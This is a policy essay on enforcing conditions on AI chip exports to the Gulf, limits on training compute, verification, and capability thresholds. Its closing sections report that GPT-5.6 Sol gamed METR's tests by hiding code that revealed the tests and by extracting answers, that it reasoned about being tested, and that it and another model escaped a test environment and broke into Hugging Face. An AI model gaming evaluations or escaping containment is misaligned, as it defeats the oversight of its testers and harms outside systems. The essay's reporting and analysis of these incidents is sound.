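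By removing the equipment, G42 also gave up its main alternative to American chips, because Huawei is one of the few companies that might eventually replace Nvidia as a supplier. This made G42 more dependent on the United States and the next American threat more serious, whereas an ally that cancels a reprocessing plant keeps its other options.

### From the summit to the licences

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI. The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI. In Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The first phase was to be 18,000 Blackwell chips.

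The buyers still needed export licences. In November the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), and the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor them. People familiar with the approvals declined to describe the security conditions to Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious a buyer's lapse would have to be to violate those conditions.

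Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, so the approval of 35,000 covered less than a tenth of that. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reports that the company's first shipment arrived before the end of the year.

### Licence-free until April

The UAE gained much easier access to advanced AI chips in 2026 because of its role in the war with Iran. It carried out dozens of airstrikes alongside the United States, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In July the Commerce Department let UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies bring advanced chips into the country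 without a licence, but it did not give Saudi Arabia the same exemption.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the terms. Shipments to the UAE still need a licence unless every end user is approved. The UAE government is an approved end user, but its approval does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors. The department cited the UAE's export controls as a reason for the change, but also its help against Iran and its investments in the United States. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner in a war does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

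The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only nine months, expiring on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. If the companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

A yes-or-no condition can be less precise than a numerical one. The rule, for example, does not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. Putting its most sensitive work under American control with a separate board might also be enough.

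G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Emirati officials had already been indicating that G42 planned to come mostly under American ownership, so the clause may have formalized something they had offered rather than a concession won through leverage.

The expiry date removes one common obstacle to punishment, the need for officials to act. If they do nothing, G42 loses its exemption, much as Pakistan would have lost its aid in any year the president did not sign a certificate. But presidents kept signing, and the Commerce Department can keep renewing the exemption.

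### Access for Chinese companies

The department's worldwide rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies sets a numerical limit. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries access to chips with a combined processing score of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that score to about 750 Nvidia H100s. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 750 H100s could train its V3 model in about five months. A data centre can therefore stay under the limit and still be very useful to a Chinese developer.

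G42's exemption probably doesn't free it from the November limit, which is a control on a particular use of chips. The July rule left such controls in force even for approved companies.

The conditions vary both in kind and in how anyone can check them:

| Condition | Kind | How it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Huawei equipment | Yes-or-no | Inspection of its sites; nobody has published the results of one |
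| G42 becomes a US company | Yes-or-no, but undefined | Ownership records, once the department explains what counts |
| Only approved users in the UAE receive chips without a licence | Yes-or-no | Exporters consult a published list |
| No more than the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for each company under the 2025 approvals | Degree | Officials compare shipments with the approvals |
| Security and reporting | Unpublished | The buyers report and the bureau monitors them |
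| No diversion to unauthorised users | Yes-or-no for each chip, degree for the total | In the UAE, an American export control officer works with local authorities |
| Limited computing power for Chinese companies without a licence | Degree | Exporters review the data centre's checks on its customers |

The 35,000-chip cap and the limit on Chinese access are both matters of degree, but the cap is much easier to check. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped. An exporter trying to learn who is using them has to rely on what the data centre's operator knows about its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use. That discourages exporters from choosing not to find out, but it does not expose a false record or a Chinese company hiding behind an intermediary.

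The rule addresses one kind of salami slicing by counting linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. This matters most for training, which usually needs closely connected chips. But a company that only wants to run a finished model could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, staying under the limit with each.

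The department also maintains that its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the department's claims about past arrangements contestable. The 50 percent threshold can hardly have deterred a data centre whose lawyers reasonably believed that it did not exist.

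### Holding back the next batch

Buyers receive chips in batches, so a supplier can punish a small breach by delaying or reducing one delivery. Military protection is hard to reduce by small amounts. Washington could hold back a shipment of chips to Riyadh without weakening Saudi Arabia's defenses, which matters during a war with Iran.

Humain's latest order shows how this might work. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips. About 6,000 were to arrive from late 2026 for Humain's own cloud service. Another 21,000 would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. Based on the planned electrical capacity, about 15,000 of those are for an unnamed American customer and 6,000 for the cloud service.

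Suppose the cloud service gave Chinese companies a little more computing power than the limit allowed. Washington could delay the last 6,000 chips by three months, then refuse them altogether if the breach continued. Ending all chip sales to Saudi Arabia would be absurd. Holding back the 15,000 would be a larger penalty but a worse one, because much of the harm would fall on the American customer. As with any scaled punishment, Humain would have to lose more from the delay than it gained from the breach.

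Before the July rule, approvals for chips going to the UAE could take months and often ran late, so a buyer might not have known whether a delay was a punishment or ordinary bureaucracy. To make a punishment clear, officials would have to tell the buyer privately what it had done wrong. But a quiet delay lets both governments avoid a public quarrel, as Seoul did when it described the French plant as postponed.

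Washington gave up much of this flexibility with G42 in July. Until the exemption expires, G42 can buy as many chips as its suppliers will sell it, and the obvious penalty is to end the exemption. Washington could still create a milder penalty, such as an exemption with an annual quota, but it would need to change the rule first. With Humain, it can still use the licences it already issues.

No public record shows Washington delaying or refusing a Gulf delivery because a buyer had broken a condition on security, diversion or Chinese access. Washington was earlier reluctant to sell because it feared what might happen to the chips, not to punish a breach. The buyers may have complied since then, or officials may have missed breaches or settled them in private. So nobody yet knows whether the United States would delay or refuse an instalment over a breach.

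### Chips that have already arrived

A supplier can't easily take back chips that are running in somebody else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, a data centre needs new authorisation for chips it already has if it later starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than the limit allows. But an operator that ignored this would keep the chips, and the main threat would still be to its future supplies. The department has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or blacklist companies there.

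The strength of the threat therefore depends on how many more chips the buyer wants. A country that planned to break its promises would do best to wait until most of its chips had arrived. Saudi Arabia is still far from that point. Humain plans to have about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, and the October order would supply less than 3 percent of that. New generations of chips also give buyers a reason to buy again.

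Gulf states can do little at present to avoid the American conditions by switching suppliers. Humain has begun running chips from AMD, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), but AMD is also American and needs the same permission to export. Chinese companies are the more serious long-term alternative, but they still can't make enough good chips for China, so a Gulf state that bought from them now would probably get fewer and worse chips.

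The greater doubt is whether Washington would want to stop the deliveries. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, American forces use bases there, and cutting off G42 would disrupt OpenAI's own project in Abu Dhabi. There are private interests as well. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family helped start. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale.

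The July rule also provided for favourable treatment of licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. The payments give the president a personal stake in good relations with the people he might have to punish, though they don't prove that anyone bought access to chips.

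Delaying one batch would put much less of this at risk than a complete cutoff would, so instalments should help most when the supplier is reluctant to punish. But they don't guarantee that it will act. The Reagan administration considered delaying missiles for Pakistan but did not.

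## Limits on training compute

The published American conditions on chip sales do not restrict how much computing power a buyer may use to train a model. Some laws and treaty proposals do set limits, in FLOP, on training compute. The laws use them to decide which developers have extra safety duties, while some of the proposals would ban any training run above a certain size. No government has yet made another country's chip supply depend on such a limit, so this case can show only how well the limit would hold if a government tried to impose it that way.

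A limit on training compute is a limit of degree, but compute is fairly easy to define and count. The bigger problem is that developers get a more capable model from the same compute every year, so a limit can become less effective even while everyone obeys it.

### Thresholds in law

The main rules appear in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The European Union's AI Act requires general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to undergo safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about their safety practices, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. A federal executive order also required developers to report to the government above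 10²⁶ FLOP, but it lapsed in January 2025.

DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below both thresholds. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

A developer can legally cross these thresholds, but doing so triggers duties, and it breaks the law if it neglects them. Most of these duties are yes-or-no, such as filing a report. A company might keep a model slightly below a threshold to avoid them, but it would be unlikely to give up a much better model for that reason.

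### A ban above 10²⁴

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They concede that neither government currently has the political will for it. The draft measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the group's computing speed.

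| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

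The ban would rule out training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expected danger, because better training methods could produce dangerous models with less compute. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

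They also point to nuclear precedents for a limit of degree. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. That treaty and the missile ceilings of the same decade show that rival governments have been willing to sign numerical limits.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight other proposals. Four of them name a cap, and these caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. All of these caps are arbitrary in Altman and Miller's sense, since no known change occurs in a model at any of them. Powers of ten that already appear in law may still be easier to defend than a number such as 4 × 10²⁵, much as 20 percent enrichment became a customary boundary for uranium.

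### From operations to chips

Outsiders cannot see a training run's operations, but they may be able to find the chips. The two are related by a simple formula:

time needed = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 40 percent. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

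| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The estimate of Iran's breakout time used the same kind of calculation, with centrifuges in place of chips and separative work in place of operations. In both cases, limiting the number of machines gives outsiders time to react.

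The size of a cluster can therefore serve as a proxy for total compute. Inspectors who couldn't tell whether a run had used 0.9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could still look for an undeclared building full of AI chips. The limit of 16 chips is also a limit of degree, and a 17th chip would hardly matter. But a country would need about 1,000 chips to break the training cap within a month, and it could not easily explain that many as a counting error.

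The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Sixteen chips then reach 10²⁴ operations in two years instead of five. That is still slow for a company racing its competitors, but a patient government might accept the delay.

California's penalty would matter little to a large developer. At the rent of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $140 million, and a $1 million penalty would add less than 1 percent to that.

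### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or after less than 14 months at the fastest.

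A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues, who use the threefold rate, point out that the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink at the same pace. Their limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary home computers.

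The amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon has been much more stable. Weapon designers have learned to use less, but the IAEA has not had to cut its significant quantity by two-thirds every year.

One remedy is to keep lowering the cap. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower it immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Either country might refuse if it was about to train a model that the new cap would forbid.

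The other remedy is to stop the research. The draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, but not work on particular applications such as drug discovery. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

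A research ban would be much less precise than the cap it protects. Someone would have to decide whether a new technique mainly helped doctors or all large models. A small team could also make an important discovery without many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett adds that tracking researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

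A threat to withhold chips would not stop better algorithms from getting more out of the permitted compute, because no one would have broken the cap. Nvidia's H20 also met the American chip limit and was still very useful, but the government could respond to that particular product. Officials might not learn of an algorithmic improvement until someone had already used it.

### Compute spent after training

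A cap on the original training run does not stop a developer from improving the finished model by training it further or by letting it run for longer on each problem (inference scaling).

The draft treaty's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training is meant to deal with the first problem, since anyone can already download many powerful models. But the limit on clusters does little to enforce this cap, because someone could break it using a cluster small enough to need no monitoring. Sixteen chips could perform 10²³ operations in about six months on the table's assumptions, or in ten weeks on those of Scher and colleagues.

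The draft leaves people free to run existing models for as long as they like. Barnett suggests that reaching dangerous abilities this way might take so much computing power that it would require a large, monitored cluster anyway. If not, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. That is considerably harder, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

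A cap on training has to work before anyone creates a dangerous model, because a government that deleted one could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Taiwan, by contrast, no longer had its plutonium once it had sent it to the United States.

### Runs split across sites and firms

A developer could also divide one large run among clusters that are each below the monitoring limit. Rahman's simulations suggest that this is already feasible for runs above the lower thresholds, but that the cost rises steeply for the largest runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had reached a similar view after a brief review of the research, and concluded that inspectors will need to monitor small clusters too if developers can pool them.

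*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares spreading chips across sites to splitting a bank deposit to stay below the amount that a bank must report. This is a kind of salami slicing done across places instead of over time. The draft treaty already forbids it, because chips that work together on the same task count as one cluster wherever they are, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

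Splitting a run among several companies or countries makes it harder to say who is responsible, because each could truthfully report that its own share was small. Barnett suggests, among other responses, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the number of chips they may contain. A lower limit would bring many more owners under inspection, including universities and small companies with no interest in building a dangerous model.

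### What verification could detect

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching the declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They think the first two are manageable. New chips are easy to track because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits; the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading processors; and three companies make the high-speed memory.

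Hidden chips are the hardest part. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like other commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but if someone is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

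Ownership records narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably scattered among small owners, but a million is ten times the number of chips in the largest cluster in the table.

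The table also shows how the cap affects detection. A hidden site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only a month to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help considerably in enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. For MIRI's much lower cap, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections inside one another's territory. As algorithms improve, a cap has to be lowered to remain effective, which makes violations harder to detect from outside.

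At declared sites, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips that record what they have done
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes that encourage staff to report violations
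- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

If all six worked, a cheater would have to defeat every one of them. The last three are available now, though nobody knows how often people would lie successfully or stay silent. The first three need unfinished technology, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around it until engineers make substantial progress. Their proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it would not address work in small clusters.

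### What inspectors would learn

Inspections that reveal a forbidden training run may also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of this problem. The access a government needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also expose the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a war.

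Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have shown that the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits one may see a company's commercial secrets. A cluster of AI chips is large and physical, like a silo, but like a fermenter it has many uses, since the same machines may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency.

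In War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, Daley applies this work to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. To avoid surprise, each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to limit the size of its runs. An inspector checking a declared run might still learn how fast a country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its shortages were and which sites did military work. A series of simple reports could also reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments.

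Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that it reveals only whether the inspected country is complying, and so that this country can check what its rival has collected. No one knows whether engineers could make this secure against a major government. Better analysis would help inspectors catch violations, but it would also help them draw other conclusions from the same data.

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban ran into a similar difficulty in 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how to balance doubt about compliance against exposure to inspectors. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes.

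### Responding to a breach

Most of this research stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say explicitly that they do not consider what would happen afterwards.

The MIRI draft includes some small penalties. If inspectors found that a run approved for just under 10²⁴ FLOP had used 10 percent more, the treaty's technical body could pause the run, and inspectors could refuse to approve the next one. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. These penalties are easier to impose over a small breach than the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was, because they affect one run or one site and leave the rest of the agreement in place.

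Penalties would be less reliable against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because each would have a veto over the technical body. If one blocked a penalty, the other could impose its own sanctions or resume large-scale training, which would mean giving up the restraint it had signed the treaty to obtain. A government would be reluctant to do that over a 10 percent overrun.

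The draft would have much more leverage over everyone else. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sellers would refuse countries that stayed out. Few companies can make the chips, so most governments would have no other supplier. China is the exception, because it is building its own chip industry.

Daley's imagined agreement would be easier to enforce against small breaches for a different reason. A developer planning a run close to the threshold could declare it and carry on. It would gain little except secrecy by hiding a run slightly over the threshold, so even a modest penalty might deter it. But such an agreement would not restrain anyone. Daley also doubts that a country would join if it expected a small lead in AI to become permanent, since warning its rival would put that lead at risk.

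### Are chips like fissile material?

Robichaud compares the role of computing power in AI to that of enriched uranium and plutonium in bombs, and the comparison has persuaded many people who design AI agreements. Baker and colleagues, among the more careful optimists, note that extreme dangers have brought rivals together before, as when the Cuban missile crisis led to fairly rapid cooperation. They found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but stress that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

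AI chips may be easier to control than uranium in one respect. Pakistan secretly built an enrichment plant with parts from abroad, but Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could now hide a factory capable of making leading AI chips.

Nuclear specialists are more doubtful. Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear weapons, recently wrote an essay with Chris LaRoche on the problems with the comparison. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), a companion piece by Panda and James McKeon, says that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors check that a country is not diverting civilian material to weapons. Arms control inspectors check that rivals are keeping to limits they negotiated with each other, using procedures specific to each treaty. A compute agreement between Washington and Beijing would need arms control verification, but many of its supporters take the IAEA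 as their model.

Panda and McKeon still think the nuclear record has useful lessons for AI verification, mainly that politics has held back verification more than technology has. If that is also true of AI, better sensors will not be enough to produce an agreement.

Other critics object to the nuclear comparison itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that nobody could control it without controlling computing in general. Daley accepts the nuclear record as a source of methods but notes that some Cold War treaties worked because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that hopes to win a race to advanced AI has not accepted such vulnerability.

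A chip is probably more like a centrifuge than like fissile material. Fissile material ends up inside the bomb, so inspectors who account for all of it have accounted for every possible weapon. Chips and centrifuges are machines that produce the dangerous thing, and outsiders can count them to learn how fast a country could make it. Once a model exists, it no longer depends on the chips that trained it. Governments have limited centrifuges with some success, as in Iran between 2016 and 2018, but they could calculate from the physics of enrichment how much work a bomb would take. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, though it is falling.

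### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limits on compute. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese statement said "in November 2026". The two sides also used different names for the technology, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

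Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department's new rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve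 humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not limit training.

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments may count that as the exchange, but news coverage up to 21 November did not mention a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

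## Limits on what AI models can do and how they are used

A government could limit what models can do or how people use them instead of capping training compute, and it could threaten to withhold chips from a country that crossed the limit. No government appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from tests of individual models, thresholds AI companies set for themselves, and a sentence the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in 2024.

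### The case for limiting ability

A limit on what a model can do tracks danger more closely than a limit on compute. It still applies to a dangerous model when better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to train it, or when better tools have made it dangerous after training. It also does not restrict harmless models, such as a weather forecasting model that could use an enormous amount of compute but could not attack a network.

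AI companies have mostly taken this approach in their safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Under it, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed to make weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

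A treaty could also combine the two kinds of limit. The European Union already uses a compute threshold to decide which models developers must test, and a treaty could do the same but base its penalties on the test results. This would work only if rival governments accepted the results.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the American company OpenAI. METR's usual measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

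GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On some tasks it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how the testers counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
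|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

If a treaty had banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied when measured by the standard method but exceeded the limit by either of the other two. The intervals are also wide. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the standard method leaves about a one in eight chance that the true figure was above 24 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raises that chance to about nine in ten. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

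The treaty could specify in advance how to count cheating, but different rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how well a model does the work people want from it. Counting it as success shows what the model can achieve by any means. That may be closer to what a worried government needs to know, because finding a flaw in a test environment is a hacking skill. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

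METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not let a company fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions. A rival government would probably want better evidence than a company's own scores.

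### Abilities that tests miss

A developer has to train and test a model to find out what it can do, so a breach of a capability limit tends to become apparent only once the dangerous model exists. A developer might also cross the limit by accident. A threat could prevent accidental breaches only by persuading developers to stop well short of the limit.

Anthropic's early policy included such a margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the next threshold. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic (2026)). It also acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. But an inspector who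 sees a low score cannot easily tell whether the model is weak or the test was poor, and a developer that wants a low score can get one by testing badly.

A model may also behave differently during testing. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR warned that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

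Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests don't prove that the risk is high either. The company supported a slower, more thorough laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

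### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy, sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

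In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety advocates thought this met the Critical threshold (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, admitted that the threshold's wording left room for dispute, because the flaws the models exploited may not have covered every level of severity. OpenAI continued to class GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, as "High".

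On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for another model, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data and built a new test from 20 recent flaws. No particular score marked the threshold. The company weighed the results and judged that Astra has this ability "with the right tools and access".

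A supplier that had promised to cut off chips at the Critical level would have had to decide when to act. In July, its only evidence would have been outsiders' interpretation of an incident. Waiting until September would have avoided a false accusation but let the developer decide whether it would be cut off. Acting in August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the level out, would have put the burden of proof on the developer. That rule is reasonable when tests are unclear, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that leading developers may soon be able to rule out few dangerous capabilities. A supplier would then have to cut off all of them or change the rule.

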